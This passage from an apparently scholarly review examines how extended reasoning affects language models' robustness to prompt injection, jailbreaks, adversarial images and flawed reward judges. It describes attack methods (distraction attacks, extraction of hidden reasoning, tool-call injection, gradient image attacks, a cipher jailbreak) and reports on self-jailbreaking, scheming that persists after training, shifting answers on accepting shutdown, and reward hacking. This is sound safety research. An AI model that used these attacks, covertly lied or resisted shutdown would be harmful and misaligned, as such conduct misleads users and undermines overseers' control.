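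*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) found something similar in robots controlled by models that process both images and text. Writing in a robot's surroundings slowed it down when the words made the situation seem to need more thought, but arbitrary writing did not do so reliably. A survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), also describes hidden triggers that cause long reasoning, as well as altered inputs that stop a model from ending its reasoning normally.

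These attacks mainly cause delay and expense, and the model may still give the right answer. But wasted reasoning can also lead to unsafe behaviour. Zaremba and colleagues report that their automated attacker sometimes found a distraction attack, which made the model reason about matters unrelated to the policy. The model could then use an abnormally large amount of computation and still fail.

### Do long traces cause failure?

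Zaremba and colleagues also compared chains of thought of different lengths at the same requested level of reasoning. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often when the chain of thought was among the longest 5% than when it was of median length. They describe the longest chains of thought as unproductive loops and call this failure "nerd sniping".

This result is compatible with their finding that more reasoning helps on average. The experimenter chooses the requested level, but within that level the model chooses how long to reason about each case. If it reasons longest about the attacks it finds hardest to resist, the longest traces will have high failure rates even when extra reasoning helps in every case. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

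| Requested reasoning | Attack success in ordinary cases (95% of all) | In hard cases (5% of all) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 60% | 22% |
| High | 5% | 40% | 6.75% |

More reasoning reduces the attack success rate in both groups. But if the hard cases produce the longest traces, at the high setting the model fails eight times as often on the longest 5% of traces as on a typical one. The published comparison would look the same if the model failed because it reasoned for too long.

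One way to separate the effect of reasoning length from that of question difficulty is to compare several answers to the same question. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question five times. They ranked the five answers by reasoning length and calculated the accuracy for each rank. Every question contributes one answer to each rank, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain differences in accuracy between ranks.

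In one task, models had to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant mathematical statements. The correct answer was always two. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest traces to 30% for its longest. Claude Opus 4's fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. OpenAI's o3 showed only a weak decline.

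Even this design does not show that length causes the errors, because a mistake early in the reasoning may lead a model both to reason for longer and to answer wrongly. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which they set the reasoning budget through the prompt. Claude Opus 4 again became less accurate as its budget increased, which is good evidence that asking it to reason longer caused some of its errors. DeepSeek R1's steep decline did not recur, so its long traces in the first test may have mostly resulted from early mistakes.

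The pattern also depends on the task. With distracting code in the prompt, o3 became more accurate as its reasoning budget increased, while Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 all did worse when their reasoning naturally ran longer, but results with set budgets were mixed. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate with long reasoning.

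None of these tasks involved an attacker, but they are relevant to prompt injection because an attacker who can add text to a web page can add distractions as well as instructions. The missing experiment for attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini is to run each attack many times at a fixed setting and compare short and long traces of the same prompt.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Most tests of longer reasoning evaluate only the final answer. Open models and some commercial services show their full chain of thought, so an attacker may find something useful there even if the final answer is safe. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated their tests, evaluating the reasoning trace instead of the answer.

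R1-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, resisted injected instructions about 90% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. Its resistance to attempts to extract secrets fell by roughly 60%. Resistance to harmful requests fell by 20–40% across the models. The researchers call this decline in resistance with more computation an inverse scaling law.

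They explain it with a simple probability argument. Suppose that each token in the trace has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it. The chance that a trace of $L$ tokens avoids doing so is at most $(1-p)^L$, so the chance of at least one harmful token is

$$\Pr(\text{harmful token}) \ge 1-(1-p)^L.$$

If $p$ is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000.

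The weak point is the assumption that the risk never falls below $p$. A model that has just recognised an injected instruction and decided to ignore it may be much less likely to follow it later. If $h_i$ is the risk at token $i$ when no earlier token was harmful, the probability is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{L}(1-h_i).$$

The total probability approaches 100% only if the sum of the per-token risks grows without limit. If the per-token risk starts at 0.0001 and halves every 1,000 tokens, the total probability never exceeds about 13%, however long the trace becomes.

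The measurements for R1-Qwen-14B do not fit a constant risk per token well either. A fall to 90% resistance in the first 100 tokens implies a risk of about 0.001 per token. At that rate, resistance would drop below 20% by about 1,500 tokens and be near zero at 16,000. If measured resistance at 16,000 tokens was close to 20%, the average risk over the whole trace was about a tenth of that rate. Some prompts probably cause a failure almost immediately and others rarely do.

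The direction of the result also follows largely from how the researchers measured it. With budget forcing, a long trace begins the same way as a short one and then continues, so a secret key that appears in the first 100 tokens is still there after 16,000. Apart from random variation between samples, resistance to this kind of leak can therefore only stay the same or fall as the budget grows, even if the model becomes more careful as it reasons. The experiment's contribution is to show that the fall is large.

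As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, whether a harmful token in the trace does damage depends on what the attacker wants. A leaked secret is a loss wherever it appears, and dangerous instructions may be as usable in the trace as in the answer. But someone who injects instructions usually wants to change what the model finally does. The test counts a failure if the trace contains the answer to the injected question, even if the model then ignores that question in its reply. The fall from 90% to below 20%, though the most dramatic result, is therefore also the least worrying. Over the same range of budgets, most of the models' final answers became more resistant.

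Hiding the trace removes much, but not all, of this risk. Wu and colleagues cite a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants tried to extract the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini. Each model revealed it at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. That is a low rate, but a single success may be enough to expose a secret key.

### Tool calls during reasoning

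Hiding the reasoning offers no protection when the reasoning can trigger actions. Some models can search the web, run code or call other programs before they finish thinking. If an injected instruction causes one of these calls to send out a private file, the file has leaked even if the reasoning is hidden and the final answer is safe.

Wu and colleagues tested this with 750 examples in which injected text tried to trigger a particular tool call. Phi-4-reasoning, an open Microsoft model, resisted every attack with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens but only about 87% of attacks with a budget of 8,000. A single failure anywhere in the trace can do real harm here, so the argument about accumulating risk applies more directly.

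The experiment was only a simulation, because the open models had no built-in ability to call tools while reasoning. The researchers told them in the prompt that they could, and showed them the format. A model trained to call tools while reasoning might recognise unsafe calls better, or might make calls more readily. Developers can also check each call before it runs, which addresses the danger more directly than hiding the surrounding text.

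Models may also be vulnerable to text inserted partway through their reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted misleading passages that looked like the models' own writing into their chains of thought. Larger models were less robust than smaller ones to short, irrelevant passages. Outsiders can also insert text mid-reasoning through tool results, although a well-designed system labels such text as external.

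Tests on complete agents do not show a consistent effect of reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 compares three models with and without extended thinking. The table gives the share of single injection attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

| Model | Thinking | Coding | Operating a computer | Browsing the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | On | 18.3% | 41.8% | 20.45% |
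| Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 31.6% | 19.0% | 16.23% |
| Opus 4.5 | On | 0.3% | 28.0% | 6.40% |
| Opus 4.5 | Off | 0.7% | 35.4% | 5.06% |
| Opus 4.6 | On | 0.0% | 17.8% | 0.29% |
| Opus 4.6 | Off | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.49% |

Thinking cut attackers' success rate against Sonnet 4.5 by more than a third in coding but more than doubled it when the model operated a computer. After 200 attempts per goal, however, attackers of the computer-using agent had succeeded on 92.9% of goals both with and without thinking.

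Opus 4.6 was less robust with thinking on a separate Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts was 21.7% with thinking and 14.8% without. Anthropic did not see this in its other tests of the model, and it could not investigate the cause because it had no access to the benchmark's scenarios or the model's outputs. It says thinking made earlier Claude models more robust, but the results for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in the same document include exceptions.

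The attack rates are now out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's own software. In a general Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These improvements do not show whether reasoning helps, because the models and their safeguards also changed.

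An agent's run can also grow longer because it takes more steps, and each step may expose it to more untrusted material. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on long tasks and recorded 41,824 runs under attack. It found that attack success was associated with run length but does not treat length as the cause. Longer runs may involve harder tasks or more contact with the attacker's text, just as long reasoning traces may come from harder prompts.

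### Reasoning into a wrong conclusion

A model can also reach an unsafe conclusion when a plainly harmful request contains no adversarial trick. In what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, the model generates a justification for the request during its reasoning. For example, if a user asks how to steal credit card details, the model may assume that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defences, or that the question is hypothetical.

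Self-jailbreaking occurred in models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters that had received further training in reasoning, mostly on mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests. Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20–60% of the reasoning models' harmful answers. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had noted during its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal.

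To test whether the excuses had an effect of their own, Yong and Bach stopped one model, s1.1-7B, when it produced an excuse. They regenerated that sentence until it no longer contained one, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. They then measured the model's internal activity along two directions, one associated with compliance and the other with seeing a request as harmful. Over 102 cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. The replacements changed them by only −0.2 and 0.1, respectively.

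This is good evidence that the sentences changed the model's internal state, but the comparison does not measure how often replacing a sentence would have changed the final answer. In a separate test, artificially strengthening the harmfulness signal after an excuse made the model refuse more often, which suggests that the change in internal state affects the model's behavior.

The study does not show that longer reasoning makes self-jailbreaking more common, because every model had the same budget of 500 tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) did vary the length, giving 100 harmful instructions to s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. The model complied with 27% when a short placeholder replaced its reasoning and with 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer than usual. That difference is far too large to be chance, but the longer condition also changed the prompt, which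 may have made the model more likely to comply. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate stayed steady as the budget grew, so a larger budget does not have this effect on every model.

Longer reasoning can similarly turn correct answers to harmless questions into wrong ones. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes. In one, they gave the probability that two people in a room share a birthday and asked how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 often recognised the paradox and applied a complicated solution to it, and their accuracy fell as their reasoning budgets grew. Adding irrelevant statements tended to improve accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because the statements made the paradox harder to recognise.

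In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. When it reasoned longer, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studies questions about what other people know or believe. It concludes that most reasoning models cannot judge how much reasoning such questions need, especially the complex ones. The models could answer the questions, but their reasoning strategy made them do worse.

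Longer reasoning can also change a model's stated attitude to being switched off. Gema and colleagues asked models whether they would accept it. As reasoning increased, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. The researchers highlighted this test because its trends were unusually clear, and most of their other safety tests showed little or no consistent change. Sonnet 4's answers also often expressed doubt about whether its stated preference was real, so they are weak evidence about what it would do if someone tried to switch it off.

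## What a model must already know for reasoning to protect it

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a language model to respond safely under attack. The model must be able to tell data from instructions and know which instructions take priority. There must be a specification, a set of rules for what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts. The model must know these rules, and it must be able to apply them to particular cases, including cases unlike its training data. The researchers say that their evidence concerns only the last condition, and that longer reasoning is not a complete solution even there.

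Their text tests met these conditions to different degrees, which helps explain why reasoning worked so much better on some than on others.

| Condition | Arithmetic with an untrusted passage | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| The model can separate the parts of its input | Tags mark the attacker's text | The attacker may write the whole prompt |
| A specification exists | One clear rule | A policy with ambiguities and loopholes |
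| The model knows it | The rule is in the prompt | The model relies on its safety training |
| The model can apply it to unfamiliar cases | More reasoning helps | Mixed results |

A model must also perceive its input correctly before it can apply a rule to it. Text attacks usually leave the words readable, but an attack on an image can damage the evidence the model reasons about.

### Images made to mislead other models

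Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, on two sets of difficult images. ImageNet-A contains natural images selected because they are hard to classify. Attack-Bard contains 200 images altered slightly to mislead Google's Bard. Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, differs from the original by at most 16, a limit called the perturbation budget and written $\varepsilon = 16/255$.

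More reasoning generally made o1-v more accurate on both sets, but the gain on the attacked images was small. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that the attack success rate on Attack-Bard fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown, a difference of about 14 images.

Even this gain may not be resistance to the attack, because any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, and o1-v also became more accurate on the unaltered versions of the same images. In the arithmetic tests, only the attacker's chosen answer counted as a success. The image test also reused an existing attack that nobody had optimised against o1-v. An attacker who did so could probably succeed more often.

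In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) had already found a similarly modest benefit in three older models. Step-by-step reasoning made the models more robust to existing image attacks, "but not substantially". The researchers then designed an attack that bypassed the reasoning and worked much better than the existing ones.

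Extra computation does little to improve perception, even without an attacker. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) found only small improvements, in a few categories, on a benchmark that mainly tests perception. *Test-time Scaling over Perception* (2026) reports that an early mistake about what an image shows tends to reinforce itself as the reasoning continues. The paper proposes using the computation to produce several independent readings of the image and discarding the unreliable ones.

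### The RICH hypothesis

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* proposes a general explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). Under this hypothesis, extra inference-time compute adds more robustness when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input.

The idea depends on compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who has seen red cubes and blue balls can recognise a blue cube. Similarly, a model that has learned separately to follow instructions and to recognise objects in distorted images may be able to follow an instruction about a distorted image, even if its training never combined the two. If the model cannot make sense of distorted images, more reasoning does not improve the information it reasons from, much as extra search helped KataGo little while its network misjudged rings.

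LLaVA-v1.5, an open model with no training on attacked images, described an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, as an abstract picture of a person swimming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which saw only the description, chose the label "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5, a related model trained extensively on attacked images, described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude answered "redshank" at low effort and correctly chose "American coot" at high effort. Across the Attack-Bard dataset, Claude at low effort with a robust model's descriptions was more accurate than o1-v at its highest reasoning level.

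### Attacks that use the model's gradients

Three versions of LLaVA differ in their adversarial training. The original had none. FARE-LLaVA's image encoder, the part that converts a picture into numbers for the language model, received light adversarial training with a budget of 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA saw attacked images throughout its training, with a budget of 8/255. Under attack, the original averaged 1.0 across four image tasks, FARE-LLaVA averaged 20.1, and Delta2-LLaVA averaged 61.5.

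In the main experiment, each model had to name the shape, colour or texture of an object in one word. The attacker could see the model's weights and looked for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that made a wrong answer $\tilde y$ as likely as possible given the prompt $t$:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x+\delta,\, t).$$

It used projected gradient descent (PGD), which calculates how to change each pixel, takes a step in that direction and then brings any excessive change back within the budget. The measure of robustness was the number of steps the attacker needed, up to 100.

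These models were not trained to reason at length, so the researchers increased computation by lengthening the prompt. They told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the image, then repeated a true statement, such as that the ball was round, up to five times. The table gives averages over three properties of four objects.

| Model | Perturbation budget | Steps with no statement | With one | With five |
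|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At the larger budget, five statements made attacks on Delta2-LLaVA take about 2.5 times as long, but attacks on the original LLaVA only 1.2 times as long. At the smaller budget, the attack on Delta2-LLaVA always failed. Replacing the statements with random tokens gave Delta2-LLaVA a smaller and less consistent benefit, so a longer prompt does not explain the whole effect. That check used only one image and two runs.

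This is a poor test of reasoning because the added text contains the correct answer. A model that ignored the picture and copied the statement would resist every attack. About two-thirds of Delta2-LLaVA's gain also came from the first statement, which supplies new information that the later ones only repeat. The experiment therefore shows that robust models make better use of a helpful instruction, but not that they make better use of longer reasoning.

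The successful attacks also looked different. The original LLaVA called a football a cube after changes that looked like random noise and left the ball round. To get the same answer from Delta2-LLaVA, the attacker had to make the ball look like a cube, and the cube had to be more convincing when the prompt included the rule and the statement. The "wrong" answer was then partly a correct description of the altered picture.

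In a second experiment, researchers put insulting text in an image and told the model to describe only the parts that were not text. They started its answer with a correct description, so it could obey the rule by stopping there. The attacker adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat the insult. The attacker's loss is higher when the insult is less likely. After 300 steps, the loss for Delta2-LLaVA was 21.1 with the rule and 12.4 without it. The rule made no real difference for FARE-LLaVA, and the attack on the original LLaVA succeeded.

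The result depends heavily on that opening description. Without it, the rule helped none of the models, and when the researchers replaced it with random tokens, Delta2-LLaVA's figure rose only from 11.3 to 12.3. They argue that this fits RICH, because only a model that understands the attacked image can notice that the description already satisfies its instructions. But it also means robust training and a clear rule were not enough by themselves to stop the attack.

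### Longer reasoning about attacked photographs

The tests on Attack-Bard are closer to ordinary reasoning. Each model classified the 200 images either immediately or after writing a description of up to 500 tokens. The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the two larger models from 1,000.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean images, without and with reasoning | Attacked images, without and with reasoning |
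|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Extensive | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

Only the two adversarially trained models improved significantly on attacked images ($p < 0.01$), but this is limited evidence that reasoning helped them more than the others. LLaVA, which was not adversarially trained, gained 6.5 points and FARE-LLaVA gained 9.5, a difference of six images, and the paper does not test whether the gains differ from each other. The comparison with clean images is more persuasive. For the three models without adversarial training, the gain from reasoning was 4.5 to 6 points smaller on attacked images than on clean ones, while the other two kept their full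 gain.

Adversarial training had already protected Delta2-LLaVA from the attack, which had no measurable effect on its accuracy without reasoning (62.0% on both clean and attacked images). Reasoning then improved its classification of attacked images just as it did for clean ones.

The most informative test used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. The researchers made it use a set number of reasoning tokens, up to thousands per image, and averaged 30 runs. More reasoning gave the original model little extra robustness. After light adversarial training of the model's image encoder, more reasoning made it significantly more robust. In 2,048 tokens of reasoning about an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times. The original mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave a wrong answer.

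### Cause or correlation

The paper's conference abstract reports a "correlation" between a model's initial robustness and its benefit from computation. That word suits the three LLaVA models, which differ in the amount and type of their training as well as in robustness. The InternVL comparison is stronger because the researchers changed one model's encoder and then measured the effect of reasoning again. It is good evidence that adversarial training can make reasoning more useful. It does not show that compositional generalisation is the reason, because nobody measured how well the training data reflected each attacked image.

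The researchers said it would count against their hypothesis if extra computation preserved the gaps between models without widening them, or if it made the final results depend less on initial robustness. Neither happened with the LLaVA models. However, some versions of InternVL trained with a budget of 4/255 started out more accurate on attacked images but gained little from further reasoning. The researchers suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible gain. They may be right, but a hypothesis that allows robust models to gain either more or less is hard to refute. A stricter test would first measure how similar the attacked inputs are to the training data, then use that to predict each model's gain.

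Longer reasoning usually helped against OpenAI's soft-token attack in the arithmetic tasks, even though soft tokens can be unlike anything in the training data. This looks like a counterexample to RICH, but the two may be compatible because the tags, the rule and the final question were still ordinary text, so the model could answer without understanding the attacked passage. In an attacked photograph, the model cannot ignore the alterations because they cover the object it has to identify.

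### Teaching a model the rules

Adversarial training can help a model understand an attacked input, but the model may still not know which rules apply. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training a model to recall the text of its safety rules and reason about them before it answers. Earlier methods used the written rules only to label good and bad answers, so the model had to infer the rules from examples.

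OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It puts the relevant rules in the prompt and has a model generate answers whose chains of thought refer to those rules. It then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so the model learns to recall the rules itself. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that another model, which can read the rules, scores highly.

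In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple letter-substitution code to ask how to take payments that the police cannot trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, identifies the attempt to get around its policy and recalls the rule about facilitating wrongdoing, and then refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. On one of the company's hardest jailbreak tests, earlier models scored 22 out of 100 and o1 scored 84, according to *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a survey study with material apparently adapted from OpenAI's launch announcement.

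We cannot tell from these comparisons how much of the improvement came from learning the rules, because o1 was also a more capable model that reasoned before answering. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* notes that o1 still scored only about 95% on OpenAI's benchmark. Thezvi's *On Deliberative Alignment* points out that the jailbreaks in the test were essentially designed against models without this training.

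A model may also know the rules but fail to use them. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found that o1 did not reason about safety on every request, and that confused reasoning sometimes led it to bypass its own safeguards. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) found that newer leading models still fell short, especially when they had to follow safety and behavioural rules at the same time.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested a version of the method on open models, using reasoning from seven teacher models to train six non-reasoning students. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers, often because they were inconsistent rather than because they didn't know how to answer safely. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer on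 a single try produced safe ones more than half the time.

The unsafe answers also tended to have internal representations closer to those of the student before its safety training. Choosing the one of the eight answers whose representations least resembled the earlier model's cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and the benefit persisted after reinforcement learning. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that unsafe behaviour from the original model survives the safety training. The similarity is a correlation, but the benefit from selecting on it shows that it helps predict which answers are safe.

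OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini later received similar training against covert actions such as lying, falsifying work or hiding that they had broken rules. According to a summary of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, these actions became much less common but did not disappear. The models probably improved partly because they recognised that they were being tested, and later training to improve their capabilities reversed some of the improvement.

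## Choosing the best of many answers with an imperfect judge

Pathmanathan and Huang made their models safer by sampling eight answers to each request and keeping one. This is a form of best-of-n selection, in which a system returns whichever of $n$ answers a judge scores highest. The judge is often a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. It can also be a language model told to grade the answers, a set of software tests, or a program that checks proofs. Whether sampling more answers gives better results depends on how the judge's errors are distributed.

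### Why the winner is overvalued

Even if a judge's errors average out to zero, its score for the winner is too high on average, because selection favours answers that the judge happened to overrate. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and studied it in business decisions. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. Their corrected figures, published in 2007, show that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

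An overvalued winner can still be the best choice. Suppose the answers' true quality $X$ and the judge's error $Z$ are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is $s = X + Z$. By a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give for this situation, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

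$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)} = \frac{s}{2}.$$

Half of the winning answer's apparent advantage is judging error. Its score still rises as the number of answers $n$ grows, so its true quality rises too, half as fast.

Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the judge and gets the top score regardless of its quality. A pool of $n$ answers contains at least one such answer with probability $1 - 0.999^n$, and if it does, one of them wins. The last column of the table assumes that these answers have quality 0, the model's average.

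| $n$ | Winner's average score, no flaw | Winner's true quality, no flaw | Chance of a flawed answer in the pool | Winner's true quality, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

With the flaw, true quality peaks at around 135 answers and then collapses, even though the flaw affects the judge's score for only one answer in 1,000. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general version of this result. As $n$ grows, the chance that the highest-scoring answer is correct approaches the share of answers at the very top of the judge's scale that are correct. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of its performance in a very large pool.

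Reward models have exploitable flaws. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one genuine and one altered to exploit the judge. The models ranked the genuine answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and the largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of alteration. On one type, called hedge stripping, a three-billion-parameter model ranked the genuine answer higher only 21% of the time.

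### Where true quality peaks

Measuring over-optimisation takes a very large number of quality ratings, which would be expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices, and used them to select among answers from a GPT-3 model. True quality first rose and then fell, following the curve

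$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection moves the answers from what the model usually writes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge. The researchers chose this formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Because $d^2$ grows only as the logarithm of $n$, the decline is slow. If quality peaked at 100 answers, it would take about five million to lose the whole gain. Independent normal errors cannot produce a decline, so the judges' errors must have been of another kind. Larger judges and judges trained on more comparisons gave better results.

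These experiments used very old models, but later work found the same pattern. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 44 million parameters and used them to choose among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality again peaked and then fell. True quality also eventually fell in a separate, artificial test, where the judge was perfect except among the answers it scored highest, for which higher scores meant lower quality.

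Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a limit on how far the chosen answer can fall short of a good one. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the judge's typical error on the model's ordinary answers and $C$ is larger when the model seldom produces good ones. The first term falls as the pool grows, because a good answer is more likely to be in it. The second rises, because selection can make a rare, badly misjudged answer up to $n$ times as likely to appear. The two balance at an $n$ of roughly $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases where the loss really does grow as $\sqrt{n}$.

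One experiment used four judges to choose among answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. With the weakest judge, choosing from 8,192 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer. The other three judges still improved accuracy with 8,192 answers, so if they ever make it worse than a single answer, that happens only with more.

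A better-trained judge can safely choose from more answers, but the gains in quality are small. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality and trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. With $M$ comparisons, the achievable improvement grew roughly as

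$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)},$$

where $K$ is $d^2$ in Gao and colleagues' notation, or about $\log n$. Once $\log n$ exceeds $\log M$, a larger pool has nothing more to gain from the judge's training and increases the risk of over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

### Answers that pass an imperfect test

Some judges only accept or reject. A system can then generate programs until one passes a set of tests. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability $p$, and the tests accept correct programs at rate $\tau$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. For a single task, Iyengar gives the chance of ending up with a correct program after at most $n$ attempts as

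$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}\left[1-\bigl(1-\tau p-f(1-p)\bigr)^n\right].$$

The fraction in front is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and more sampling cannot raise the chance of success above it. With $p = 10\%$, $\tau = 90\%$ and $f = 5\%$, the chance of success is 9% with one attempt, 51% with ten and never more than 67%. The curve flattens instead of falling because the system does not favor any accepted program over another.

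Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used each set's original tests to accept programs and a much larger number of hidden tests to determine which were correct. For several weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

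Strong models' mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs, but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. A larger share of GPT-4o's accepted programs were still correct, because it wrote far fewer wrong ones.

Stroebl and colleagues also scored the results, giving one point for a correct program, subtracting up to eight for an accepted but wrong one, and giving nothing if no program passed. The best limit on attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the computation used, and for some weak models it was zero. Later attempts go to the tasks still unsolved, which tend to be the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

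Search guided by a judge is more vulnerable to the judge's mistakes, because discarding a good partial answer also discards everything that could have followed from it. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the search generated eight continuations for each line of reasoning it kept. On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model was more than 20 percentage points ahead of independent sampling when each method produced one complete solution, but behind when each produced 16. On harder mathematics problems, search guided by a value model fell behind independent sampling at four solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32. Of the failed value-guided searches analyzed, 77% to 89% had generated a promising line of reasoning and then discarded it.

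The comparison counts a problem as solved if any of the complete solutions is correct. A system that must return one answer would still need a judge to pick a correct one, so independent sampling's real advantage would be smaller.

### Stopping earlier or selecting less greedily

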